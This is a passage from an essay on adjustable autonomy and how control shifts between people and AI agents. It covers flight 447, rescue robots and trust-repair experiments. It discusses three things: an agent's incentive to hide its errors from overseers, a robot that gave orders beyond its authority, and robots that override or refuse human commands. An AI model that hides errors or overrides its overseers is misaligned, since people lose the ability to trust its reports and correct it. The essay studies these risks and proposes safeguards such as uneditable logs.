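An operator may also be busy with another vehicle or away from the desk when a van needs help. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) treats this as a basic design problem. It describes a semi-autonomous system as one that can work alone under some conditions but may need a person's help to reach its goal. The system is in a live state as long as it can reach the goal, with or without help, and at a dead end once it can't reach the goal even with help. A Mars rover waiting for instructions with a charged battery is in a live state, while one with a flat battery that it can't recharge is at a dead end.

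Zilberstein calls a semi-autonomous system strong if its planning takes human help into account and it always keeps itself in a safe state, and weak otherwise. Whether a system is strong depends on a stated model of how people behave, which should include delays and mistakes.

Suppose a rescue robot needs four minutes of battery power to return to the entrance, and the rescuer may take up to six minutes to answer a request. A strong robot would ask for help while it still had at least ten minutes of power, so that it could get back if no answer came within six minutes. A robot that asked with eight minutes left and waited six would have too little power to return. But the guarantee depends on the six-minute figure. If the rescuer is trapped behind a door for fifteen minutes, even a strong robot that asked with ten minutes left will run out of power if it keeps waiting.

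There are usually too many situations to plan for all of them in advance. Zilberstein proposes that the system should plan first to stay in a live state and only then to reach its goal efficiently. He hypothesizes that a fairly small plan can often cover everything needed for safety while leaving parts of the route to the goal unplanned. For the robot, the safety plan might contain only the battery rule and the way back.

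This approach suits an agent that people distrust, since the agent does not rely on them to rescue it at short notice. One suggested safeguard suits such an agent less well: to protect itself against human error, a strong system may override human actions that lead to a dead end. A robot that has already exceeded its authority would then have a standing reason to refuse orders, based on the judgment that people doubt. It would be better to give this power to a simple separate program whose decisions the rescuer can understand and verify, such as one that checks only the battery.

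Car regulators have adopted part of the same idea. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in place of the driver. RDW's *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority, explains that the original rules allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h in one lane, while the amended rules allow 130 km/h and lane changes. The regulation's text, as published by the car industry information service MarkLines, requires the system to hand over the driving safely and to be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond appropriately. When the system asks the driver to take over, it must also suspend any built-in display the driver has been using for something other than driving. The driver can override the system at any time.

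The requirement to stop means that the car isn't left uncontrolled when the driver is inattentive, but a stationary car on a fast road is itself a hazard. Stopping is a better last step in a traffic jam at 20 km/h than among trucks moving at 90 km/h.

Under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that only assist the driver, the driver is always expected to be in control, according to the version on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database. Responsibility therefore never passes to the car, and there is no legal handover. There can still be a practical handover, because a driver whose attention has drifted while the car was steering has to work out what is happening before doing anything useful.

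### Air France flight 447

An aircraft cannot stop in midair, so when its automation gives up a function, the pilots have to perform it. This makes flying a demanding test of graceful degradation. A reduction in autonomy is graceful only if the human and the agent together keep working safely. If the human is overwhelmed, the team has failed, even if the machine gave up its functions in a sensible order.

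On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the computers received conflicting speeds, and within seconds the automation had stopped performing four functions.

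| What the automation gave up | What this left to the pilots | How they could tell |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnected | Steering by hand | A loud alarm and a warning light |
| The automatic throttle disconnected and froze the thrust | Setting the thrust | A flashing message and a repeated chime |
| The flight control software switched from "normal" to "alternate" rules | Keeping the aircraft out of a stall and steadying its roll | A text message and a small red flag beside the speed scale |
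| The flight directors' guidance bars vanished from the screens | Judging how far to raise or lower the nose | The missing bars, although the buttons for them stayed lit |

The autopilot disconnected first, and the automatic throttle soon after. At almost the same moment as the autopilot disconnected, the flight control software, which converts the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, switched to alternate rules. The software normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, but under the alternate rules it only warns of one.

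The machine itself degraded in a fairly orderly way, shutting off functions that needed a reliable airspeed and keeping others. If the pilots had left the pitch alone, the aircraft would have stayed nearly level for a short time. They would soon have had to add thrust, because the engines were running at 84% fan speed and level flight needed 95%.

The copilot at the controls made large roll corrections and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, at up to 7,000 feet per minute, and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously and continued for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection but did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

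Eleven seconds after the disconnection, one of the copilots said, "we've lost the speeds", but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the display didn't show this. Its messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle, and kept replacing one another while a copilot tried to read them out. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

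About a minute after the disconnection, all three airspeed displays agreed again. The original fault was over, but the aircraft was already outside the conditions in which it could fly normally.

Nobody had cut the automation's autonomy out of distrust, but trust still affected how the crew responded to the functions that remained. The stall warning was correct, but BEA suggests that the crew may have doubted it, partly because it had sounded briefly just after the disconnection. The guidance bars were misleading. They came back on the screens four seconds before the continuous warning and indicated a climb, and BEA thinks it likely that they influenced the copilot who was flying. The bars returned automatically as soon as the computers found enough consistent data, whereas the autopilot and automatic throttle could return only if a pilot pressed a button.

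The automation moved down the ladder from acting to advising, stopped advising, and then resumed advising without anyone's agreement. BEA questions whether the bars should reappear automatically. The same doubt applies to any agent that people have reduced to an adviser or silenced. Its advice should return only when someone asks for it, with a clear indication of what it now relies on.

The stall warning software treated its measurements as invalid when all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A pilot relying on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

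The BEA's criticism extends beyond this crew. The aircraft's safety case assumed that pilots would first control the flight path, then quickly diagnose the failure and find the right procedure. If surprise prevents them from controlling the flight path, the later steps fail too. Other crews who lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise had also not done everything the safety case assumed. Almost all those who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and none carried out the emergency maneuver for unreliable airspeed.

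BEA attributes this accident to a combination of training, display design, teamwork and the pilots' inputs, and a single accident cannot show how often such handovers fail. It does show that a reduction in autonomy can be orderly for the machine but abrupt for the people taking over. Within a few seconds, the pilots had to steer, manage thrust, guard against a stall and diagnose the problem. With hindsight, a gentler design might have held pitch and thrust steady for a minute and given the crew a clear warning that the speeds were unreliable. Engineers would have to establish that the aircraft could do this safely with its remaining sensors.

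### How ready people are to take over

Bainbridge had described much of this pattern 26 years before the accident. Experienced operators bring an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and make it swing around the target. Physical skills decline without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner. Taking over also requires more skill than routine operation, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

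The copilot's roll corrections on flight 447 went almost from one limit of the stick to the other. They resemble the beginner's overshoot but are not clear evidence of lost skill. BEA found that the copilots had no in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude, so they may never have had the skill. It also attributed the size of the corrections to surprise and to the aircraft's unfamiliar response in roll. A company that plans to fall back on its staff should therefore check whether they ever learned the task and how long ago they last did it.

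Even a skilled person needs time to understand the present situation before taking over. Bainbridge notes that manual operators in process plants may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. A person who has to act at once has very little information. They also cannot stay informed by watching the automation continuously, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

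Bainbridge concludes from these limits that people can take over if the process can safely run on for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If that response can't be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Between these cases, people can sometimes gain time with a response they have practiced until it needs no thought. For the crew of flight 447, that response would have been to set a known pitch and thrust, which they had not practiced at high altitude.

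Later experiments broadly support Bainbridge's account. The US National Academies' review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) explains why people lose track of work that automation does for them. They monitor poorly, the system gives them too little feedback, and they become less involved as automation increases. They also use the time they gain to do something else, which is often why an organization bought the system.

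The review quotes a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues on the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that a taller tree falls harder. More automation improves the joint performance of people and machines while everything works, but it makes people more dependent on the automation and can make their performance worse when it fails. The effect is strongest when automation carries out a whole function, from gathering information to acting on it. Also, the less often a system fails, the less likely its operators are to be aware of what they need to know when it does fail.

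The review gives only weak support for keeping every agent at a middle level of autonomy so that people stay alert. People understand the situation better at middle levels than under full automation, but generally not well enough to overcome the problem. Answering a robot's requests for approval all day is not enough to prepare the rescuer to steer it.

Regular turns at manual control have a better record. According to the National Academies, studies that mixed periods of manual work into automated tasks found lower workload, more involvement during the manual periods, better joint performance and better retention of skill. Bainbridge had suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, with simulator practice where that was impossible. People do their part of the work more slowly than the machine would, but a team that expects to reduce an agent's autonomy one day may still find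 the practice worthwhile, because the reduction won't work if people can't do the tasks they take back.

Bainbridge also saw that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies as well as set responses. Flight 447 shows that even a known fault can look unfamiliar. The copilots had practiced dealing with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator a few months earlier. In the exercise, the readings disagreed and no failure messages appeared, while in the real event the messages came in quick succession. Pilots in such exercises also know roughly what is coming, so they do not practice being surprised.

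A person has much less time to take over a car than most industrial processes. Zilberstein cites research in which drivers failed to slow down enough for a curve unless they had scanned across it some five to eight seconds before reaching it. In that time, a car travels between 83 and 133 meters at 60 km/h, and between 181 and 289 meters at 130 km/h. Those people were already driving, whereas someone who has been reading must first look up and find the curve, so the car has to request help even earlier. Suspending the driver's other displays, as Regulation 157 requires, should help the driver look up, but it can't make up for not having followed the traffic.

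A human taking over needs a signal that explains what has changed, as well as enough time to react. Most of the operators in Mercier and colleagues' first experiment had time to react but did not understand why their robot was turning back. On flight 447, the autopilot alarm got the pilots' attention at once but did not indicate why the autopilot had disconnected.

Most of this evidence concerns automation that fails while people are relying on it. Taking over may be easier once trust is lost, because people who distrust a robot usually watch it more closely. After ten minutes of distrust, the rescuer may know the robot's movements better than someone who has relied on it throughout. The rescuer doesn't have this advantage at the moment the robot violates their trust, which may come after a long period of inattention.

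The other difference is timing. A fault determines when people have to take over, but an agent that has only lost their trust can usually keep working while they prepare. The rescuer could begin by requiring approval for the robot's orders, follow its route on the map for a few minutes, and take over the choice of rooms only after getting to know the building. With twenty minutes left, preparation as long as the plant operators' would use up most of the mission, so the rescuer would do better to take over only the orders, which need the least preparation, and leave the searching to the robot. If the robot is doing something dangerous, the rescuer should stop it first and then decide what it may do.

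## Who decides on a change of control

With twenty minutes left, the rescuer decides to take back the robot's power to give orders but let it keep searching. The robot could instead have given up this power itself, the team could have agreed before the mission that a robot would lose it after a single unauthorized order, or a commander outside the building could have radioed the instruction. Each of these four arrangements has advantages and tends to fail in a different way.

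### The human operator

The person working with the agent is the obvious one to decide, because it is their trust that has fallen and they know how far without inferring it from behavior. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) gives further reasons for making the human the leader: it preserves accountability and the person's sense of agency (the experience of controlling one's own actions), and it lets the person step in promptly when the system departs from expectations. The leader sets goals, makes strategic decisions and monitors the system, without steering every movement.

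Stepping in promptly requires attention, and a person whose agent is misbehaving may have little to spare. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarizes Rayo and colleagues' reanalysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Flight crews were central to resolving the automation's misbehavior, which they did by reconfiguring it. But they could struggle to reconfigure it fast enough to keep up with events, and too many alerts could hide the cues they needed. The study therefore supports giving crews the power to reconfigure automation, but it also shows that they may be too busy to use that power well.

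People may also leave the initial setting unchanged. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) cites an experiment by Alan and colleagues, who let people choose how much autonomy to give software that helped them switch between electricity tariffs. Half moved it from the lowest level to a middle one, the rest left it at the lowest, and nobody chose full autonomy. Those who kept the lowest level may have preferred it. If they just never got around to changing it, the same habit would leave an agent that starts with high autonomy in control for too long.

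An operator deciding alone can also be wrong about the agent, as the gas-leak exercise showed.

### The agent as judge of its own case

An agent can detect some problems before any person, because it has direct access to its battery level, sensor readings and plan. It can also check them continuously while the person does something else.

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* tested an agent that adjusted its own autonomy in a simulated office, where it and a human sorted deliveries of books and documents. The researchers based its rules on five criteria:

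- how confident the agent is that it can do the task
- how much harm a failure would do
- what the agent believes the human is doing and intends to do
- whether the human or the agent is better at the task
- whether the change would require the human to act differently

For example, only the agent could fetch the labels that the human needed for documents. It brought a label if it was confident about which color the human needed, and otherwise it asked.

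Fifty people took part, ten with this agent and ten with each of four versions whose autonomy stayed fixed. Teams with the adjusting agent scored 220 points on average, compared with 211 at the highest fixed level and between 197 and 206 at the others. The researchers conclude that performance was best with the adjusting agent, but none of the differences in score was significant, and the gap between it and the highest fixed level was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the adjusting agent or the one fixed at the highest level than with the other three, probably because both could answer the door without asking.

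This agent had done nothing to lose anyone's trust. When an agent has lost people's trust, there are three reasons to doubt its judgment about its own autonomy, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The fault that cost the agent its trust may also distort its judgment. Investigators have seen this happen in automation. On flight 447, the stall warning stopped mid-stall because the software rejected the low airspeeds as invalid. More generally, Woods reports from the 18 aviation cases that software meant to catch failures in other automation can miss a failure and delay the crew's diagnosis, or raise a false alert that leads the crew to do the wrong thing.

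In a harmless case from a pilot study for the office experiment, a highly autonomous agent misjudged which label the human needed and brought the wrong one without being asked. One participant, who was handling green documents, complained that "he wants to bring me a blue label". If an agent calculates its confidence from the same mistaken picture of the situation, it will have no reason to ask.

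The case that this would also happen after a violation of integrity rests only on argument, but the argument is strong. If the rescue robot ordered its partner into the corridor because it gave its search plan too much weight, it would probably conclude for the same reason that it should keep the power to give orders.

An agent may also give up control at a bad moment, as has happened in aviation. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) gives an example of the hidden compensation that Bainbridge objected to. When ice forms on the wings, automation can offset the uneven lift until it nears its limit, and the crew takes over too late or unprepared. Two decades later, Woods still lists "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control" among the findings from the 18 cases. In these cases the automation was reaching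 a limit or failing, and nobody had stopped trusting it beforehand. But a robot that handed over the steering as soon as it detected a loss of trust, halfway down a staircase, would create the same problem.

The remaining worry is that an agent may have a reason to hide its errors if reporting them costs it autonomy. Suppose a company restricts its database agent after every error it learns of. Let R be the cost to the agent, in whatever terms its training rewards, of the restriction that follows a reported error. Let D be the cost of the restriction that follows a hidden error that people discover, and q the probability that they discover it. Reporting is the better policy for the agent only if

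R ≤ qD.

If people find one in five hidden errors, the restriction for hiding an error has to be at least five times as bad for the agent as the restriction for reporting one. If the restrictions are the same, the agent does better by hiding an error whenever there is any chance that people won't find it.

If engineers select agents by how much work they complete, and restricted agents complete less, the engineers will tend to keep agents that leave errors out of their reports, even if those agents have no wish to deceive. But this argument applies only if training or selection rewards autonomy or the work it makes possible. A robot that follows fixed rules has no such incentive, and neither did the agent in the office experiment, so that experiment cannot show how strong the effect is.

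A company could encourage an agent to report its own errors by restricting it less when it does, much as some aviation reporting schemes shield pilots who report their mistakes. But the company cannot promise to impose no restrictions, because a reported error may be a good reason to restrict the agent. It is better to record the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot edit. As the probability q of finding a hidden error approaches 1, the agent no longer benefits from hiding errors, even if the company does not restrict it more harshly for doing so.

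Despite these problems, people should still consider an agent's request for less autonomy. A robot that reports a failing sensor and asks for help is giving useful information. But people should not take the absence of such a request as evidence that the robot deserves the autonomy it has.

### Rules agreed before the work starts

Even an agent with excellent judgment causes difficulty if people can't predict what it will do. Klein and colleagues warn that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable. The more a system adapts to its operator's way of working, the less willing the operator may be to adapt in return, because the changes are confusing.

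If the rescue robot asks for approval whenever it infers that the rescuer's trust is low, and otherwise acts alone, the rescuer has to wonder at each junction whether it will wait or drive on. Predictability is one of the qualities that justify trust, so a robot that changes its role when it loses trust could lose even more.

To avoid this problem, Webb and Hunt recommend that the team write a concept of operations before the mission. It sets out which tasks the robots may do at which level of autonomy, and under what conditions the level will change. It also states what the robots must report (including when they should signal uncertainty), what they may never do, and who is responsible for what. The robot can still change its role, but the people know in advance when it will. Webb and Hunt expect this to raise trust before the mission starts, though they have not tested it.

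Klein and colleagues note that members of skilled teams become predictable to one another through long experience together, and that bureaucracies with high turnover use explicit procedures to make up for the lack of that experience. A rescuer who met the robots this morning is in much the same position as a new employee in such a bureaucracy.

A written rule makes a change predictable only if people can tell when its condition is met. If the robot needs approval to enter a room with a survivor in it, the rescuer can tell whether the rule applies by looking at the room. The grocery robot that asked for help whenever the probability of high trust fell below 0.73 also followed a fixed rule, but its supervisors could not see that probability, so the robot might have seemed to ask for help at random. Agreeing on rules in advance therefore helps much less when the rules depend on inferred trust.

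The levels should also be easy to remember. The researchers who built the office agent gave it four levels instead of the ten on a well-known scale, because people might find it hard to keep adjusting their picture of the agent to so many. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), a study of assistants in cars, found a related problem with calculated settings. Its method predicted the suitability of each level separately, so it could recommend levels 0, 1 and 4 for a function but not 2 or 3, which experts found unintuitive.

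When rules agreed in advance fail, it is usually because events do not fit them. Suppose the team agrees that the robot will need approval for everything once the rescuer has overridden it twice in five minutes. The rescuer might override it twice on a staircase only because they know the building, and the rule would then restrict a robot that had done nothing wrong. A single unauthorized order is far more serious but would not trigger the rule. Klein and colleagues make the same criticism of alarms with rigid thresholds, which tend to go off too early or too late. A team can add exceptions, but each one makes the rules harder to remember.

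Some teams also have no time to write rules. Webb and Hunt accept that people can prepare very little when they have to work with unfamiliar robots in an emergency, and suggest that fields such as the emergency services adopt a standard approach. A firefighter joining a new team would then already know what a robot will do after an unauthorized order.

*Adapt and Overcome* concludes that a team can set autonomy levels for each phase of its work according to how formal the procedures and how predictable the tasks are. A rescue team might fix the level by rule during the systematic search of empty rooms but let the rescuer decide it once a survivor is found. The researchers gave 103 people ten short scenarios about an AI teammate's autonomy in incident response, then interviewed 22 of them. The study collected opinions about imagined teammates, so it does not show that setting levels this way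 would improve a team's performance.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that software teams record the autonomy level for each class of task and revise it with experience. In its example, an agent updates third-party components by itself because the team considers its automated tests and vulnerability scanner sufficient. For any change to the login system, a human must approve the agent's plan beforehand and then review each step. After three months without an incident, the team revises the rule for component updates, but it keeps the strict rule for the login system because two changes there have raised serious questions. The agent's role changes only when the team decides, so people can plan in the meantime. A rescue team can review its rules in the same way between missions, but twenty minutes is too short for such a review.

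### A supervisor outside the team

When a person and an agent disagree about how much control the agent should have, someone outside the team may judge better than either of them. A technician watching the radio link during the gas-leak exercise could have told the participants that the robots were not at fault. A supervisor can also compare teams. If five crews have cut the same model of robot back to manual control in one week, that model probably has a fault, although each crew may think they were just unlucky.

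In Webb and Hunt's framework, a remote command center can see the estimates of trust between team members and order a change of control.

A distant supervisor gets information late and incomplete. If the commander needs two minutes to find out what the robot did and one minute to decide, the second robot will have been in the side corridor for three minutes before anyone recalls it. The recall order also depends on the radio. A supervisor may also not be neutral. A commander whose superiors count the rooms searched has a reason to leave the robot's autonomy high, and a manager who fears a lawsuit has a reason to reduce it too far.

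A change from outside can also surprise the person working with the robot. In the 18 aviation cases, crews could be unsure who or what had authority over which functions, and the automation could change its configuration without making this clear. Those changes came from the automation, but a rescuer would be just as confused if a commander changed the robot's permissions without telling them. Supervisors are better suited to slower decisions, such as whether the robot should go on the next mission and with what permissions.

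### Sharing the decision

Several parties can also decide together. *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) compared three ways of setting the level of autonomy in a team of robotic searchers supervised by one person. The team performed better when the supervisor and the searchers set the level jointly than when either side had exclusive control. This held regardless of the supervisor's expertise or workload.

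Hardin and Goodrich identify two apparent requirements for this result. The agents must usually be able to make progress without waiting for a human, and the interface must help the human quickly understand and change what several agents are doing. If people distrust a robot and make it wait for approval before every action, it does not meet the first requirement. Joint decisions also assume that the agent's opinion deserves some weight. The experiment is therefore better evidence for sharing decisions with agents that people trust than with agents that have overstepped their authority.

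A team could still let the rescuer, the robot and the commander each lower the robot's autonomy, without letting the robot block a reduction. If one of them missed a problem, another could act on it, but there would be more unnecessary reductions, each of which would give the rescuer extra work. If each of the three independently had a 5% chance of making an unnecessary reduction during a mission, the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

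### Responsibility after a handover

The person who receives control may also be blamed for the outcome, no matter who decided on the change. Suppose a driverless van traveling at 50 km/h detects a child 20 meters ahead and passes control to its remote operator. Even if the operator brakes within a second, which would be very quick, the van has already covered 14 meters and needs another 12 to stop. It hits the child while the operator is recorded as being in control.

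Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. Flight 447 is one of Elish's examples. She relies on case histories, which show how blame can fall on the wrong person but not how often it does.

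Reducing autonomy can create a moral crumple zone even without an emergency. If a company requires approval for everything its database agent does, and one employee has to approve 500 changes a day, that employee will approve some mistakes without noticing them. The requirement may protect the company from blame more than from errors. Operators who expect to be blamed for such mistakes may avoid taking control at all, because nobody can blame them for the agent's own decisions.

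Webb and Hunt want the concept of operations to state how far team members are morally and legally responsible for the robots' actions, and what commanders, technicians and manufacturers are responsible for. This helps only if responsibility depends on what each person could have done. A rule that makes operators responsible as soon as they receive control would formalize the moral crumple zone, in which people are blamed for failures they had little control over. It would be fairer to make operators responsible only once they have confirmed that they are in control and have had enough time to understand the situation.

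People usually have more time when a robot hands them a moral decision than when it hands them the steering. Verhagen and colleagues studied handovers of moral decisions in firefighting. In their approach, a robot identifies morally sensitive situations and leaves the decision to a human operator. The approach aims for meaningful human control, the idea that people should be able to influence what a machine does and answer for the result. Findings in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) suggest that people prefer more involvement in such situations to more autonomy for the agent. People also took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences.

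That seems right if the explanation helps people understand what they are choosing. But if a robot leaves an option out of its explanation, the person may accept responsibility for a decision that the robot has largely made. This is a particular risk after a violation of integrity. The robot also has to recognize that a situation is morally sensitive, so it is again deciding whether to keep control. It will never pass on a moral decision that it has mistaken for a routine one. A team can reduce this risk by listing some of these situations in advance, such as any choice between two survivors.

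### What people want

When researchers ask people how much autonomy an agent should have, most want the final say. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) classified 1,535 responses from software developers about the most autonomy they would accept from AI in their work. At the median level, the AI's output takes effect only after the developer explicitly approves it. For some kinds of work, the median was one level lower, with the AI only making suggestions. Developers gave reasons such as the AI's lack of empathy and accountability. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, people choosing autonomy levels for car functions most often picked no support from the system (575 selections), followed by action with their approval (534).

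People interviewed about cyber incident response wanted an AI teammate to have more autonomy when the risk was low and wanted more control themselves when it was high, according to *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*.

People who have worked with a capable robot can be more willing to give it autonomy. Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009), in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, had ten students explore an imaginary planet with a simulated robot that they believed was real. The students measured "rocks" by finding boxes and solving the multiplication problems inside. Meanwhile, they directed the robot by voice to a place where it could transmit their results before the four-minute run ended. Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with one that could also act on its own.

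The second robot chose between its goals by multiplying each goal's importance by its urgency. Obeying orders had an importance of 1,200 and a constant urgency of 0.5, which gave it a priority of 600. Transmitting had an importance of 1,600 and an urgency that rose steadily from 0 to 0.46 over the 240 seconds, so its priority passed 600 after about 196 seconds. From then on, the robot would start transmitting even if the student hadn't told it to. A similar calculation made it start looking for a transmission point after 150 seconds. It announced what it was doing and gave a reason whenever it refused an order.

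| Average per student | Robot that could act on its own | Robot that only followed orders |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions in three runs | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Measurements completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Measurements correct | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Commands given | 54 | 80 |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands" (1 to 9) | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| "Acted like a member of the team" (1 to 9) | 7.0 | 3.5 |

Nine of the ten students gave orders that the robot refused, yet on average they rated it no more disobedient than the robot that always complied. These ratings varied so much, however, that a sample of ten could not have revealed a modest difference. The students also found the refusing robot more helpful and more capable. The improvement in correct measurements may be due to chance (p = 0.08, or about twice that in a two-sided test).

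This does not contradict the surveys, because the students saw the robot's refusals save missions that would otherwise have failed, while people answering a survey have to imagine how well an agent will perform. Schermerhorn and Scheutz recognized that their robot was always competent, and left "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's initiatives harm the team, to later work. They also expected that people might be less tolerant of disobedience from a robot in the same room. The rescuer is in the same building as a robot whose initiative was unwelcome, so the students' tolerance is weak evidence of how the rescuer would react.

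Microsoft has proposed the opposite priority for its own AI models, in a draft code from September 2026 that ranks human control above finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a model trained on it might still break it, so a company would also need to enforce the limits from outside the model.

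If the students' robot had followed such a code, it would have obeyed every order and missed more transmissions, so the code does harm when the robot is right. But the students could accept its refusals because they had no reason to doubt its judgment, whereas the rescuer cannot tell during the mission whether the next refusal would save a survivor or repeat the mistake in the corridor.

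## What reduced autonomy does to trust, and how autonomy is given back

If the rescuer stops the first robot from giving orders and the rest of the mission goes well, the rescuer may trust the robot again or remain as suspicious as before. So if trust does not recover in an experiment, that is not evidence that the work had to stop.

### A test of reduced autonomy as trust repair

Kroon tested whether reducing a robot's autonomy restores trust. Participants searched fourteen buildings in a simple computer simulation. Carrying a critically injured victim required two rescuers, so participants could not ignore the two robots.

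About four minutes in, the first robot, which searched by itself, summoned the second (the helper) without letting the participant decide. It then promised all thirty participants that it would do better, and for fifteen of them it also accepted a lower level of autonomy. With these fifteen, it now recommended removing some stones instead of announcing that it would, and the participant could tell it to keep searching. They could also press a button to bar the robot from calling on the helper, and could lift the ban later.

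| Average trust rating (0 to 100) | Promise only | Promise and less autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the violation | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| Just after the violation | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| At the end | 58.8 | 55.1 |

Trust did not recover in either group. Kroon reports that it changed after the violation by an average of −1.4 points when the robot kept its autonomy and −5.9 points when it also gave up autonomy (the second figure is slightly smaller than the averages in the table imply). The difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The changes varied so much that the true effect of also reducing autonomy could be anything from lowering trust by about 13 points to raising it by about 4.

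The experiment had little chance of detecting a repair of trust, even a complete one. The violation lowered ratings by only about four points on average. With fifteen people in each group, reducing the agent's autonomy would have had to make a difference of about 12 points to have a good chance of reaching significance.

The violation was weak partly by design, because Kroon gave the robot a reason that served the mission. One participant did not seem to notice the violation and wrote that the robots had "performed 100% on my decisions".

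The simulation also slowed down as it ran. Each time step took about a tenth of a second at the start and more than a second near the end, when participants gave their last ratings. The slowdown could easily have lowered the scores, because the questionnaire asked mostly about reliability, such as how often the robot would malfunction or function successfully. The robot also stood idle whenever a participant missed one of its questions in the chat. This may have affected the group with the less autonomous robot more, since that robot had more questions to ask.

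In Kroon's study, the robot tried to repair trust in every group. Without the promise, trust might have fallen even further, or just as far. Kroon also suspects that the longer promise and the button reminded people of the violation and gave them more to deal with.

Nine of the fifteen people who had the button used it. Eight of the nine later lifted the ban at least once, and judging by the pattern of button presses, only four still had it in force at the end. Kroon does not report why they lifted it. They may have done so because the ban forced them to go and help the first robot themselves. If so, they gave the robot its power back because they needed the help, while trust in their group was falling. Kroon compared the groups' trust and workload but not how many victims they rescued, so the experiment cannot show whether the reduction helped the work.

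The grocery robot described earlier is some evidence for the opposite, since people trusted it more after it asked for help with difficult objects. But asking for help also prevented many failures, so their trust may have risen because of the better results. The robot had also never overstepped its authority.

### Trust at different levels of autonomy

If lower autonomy by itself raised trust, people should trust less autonomous agents more even without a violation. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) compared four levels of autonomy in *Teammates Instead of Tools*. In four five-minute missions, each of 41 people supervised four simulated drones that photographed possible targets. At the lowest level, the person classified every target as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the second, the drones suggested a classification. At the third, the drones filled in the classification and the person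 confirmed it. At the highest, the drones classified targets themselves, and the person could correct the classifications afterwards.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.26). The researchers also counted how often people took photographs themselves, which they treated as a sign of distrust. People did this most when the drones suggested a classification or asked for confirmation. However, the combined test of ratings and photographs narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), and people at the lowest level may have been too busy to take extra pictures. Workload was clearly higher at the two lower levels, at about 61 out of 100, compared with 53 or 54 at the two higher levels.

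This suggests that lower autonomy can add work without adding trust. It is weaker evidence about people who have lost trust, because the drones committed no trust violation. The researchers also excluded six participants whose trust ratings or photograph counts were far from the average, although people with extreme distrust matter most here.

### Using an algorithm that people can correct

Research on forecasting provides better evidence that people will rely on an imperfect system if they keep some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test and offered a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

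In a laboratory study with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. An online study with 816 people varied the size of the permitted adjustment. In that study, 47% of people chose the model when they could make no adjustment, 71% when the limit was 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when it was only 2.

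Other researchers have repeated the experiment with mostly similar results. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, used forecasts of bicycle rentals and again found that more people chose a model when they could adjust it. Showing people how the model worked had no significant effect on their choice. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* found that letting people change the output reduced aversion, while letting them influence the input did little. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed the effect and reported problems reproducing it.

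In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had people choose between predictions from an algorithm and equally accurate ones from another person. People chose the algorithm somewhat more often when they could adjust the predictions.

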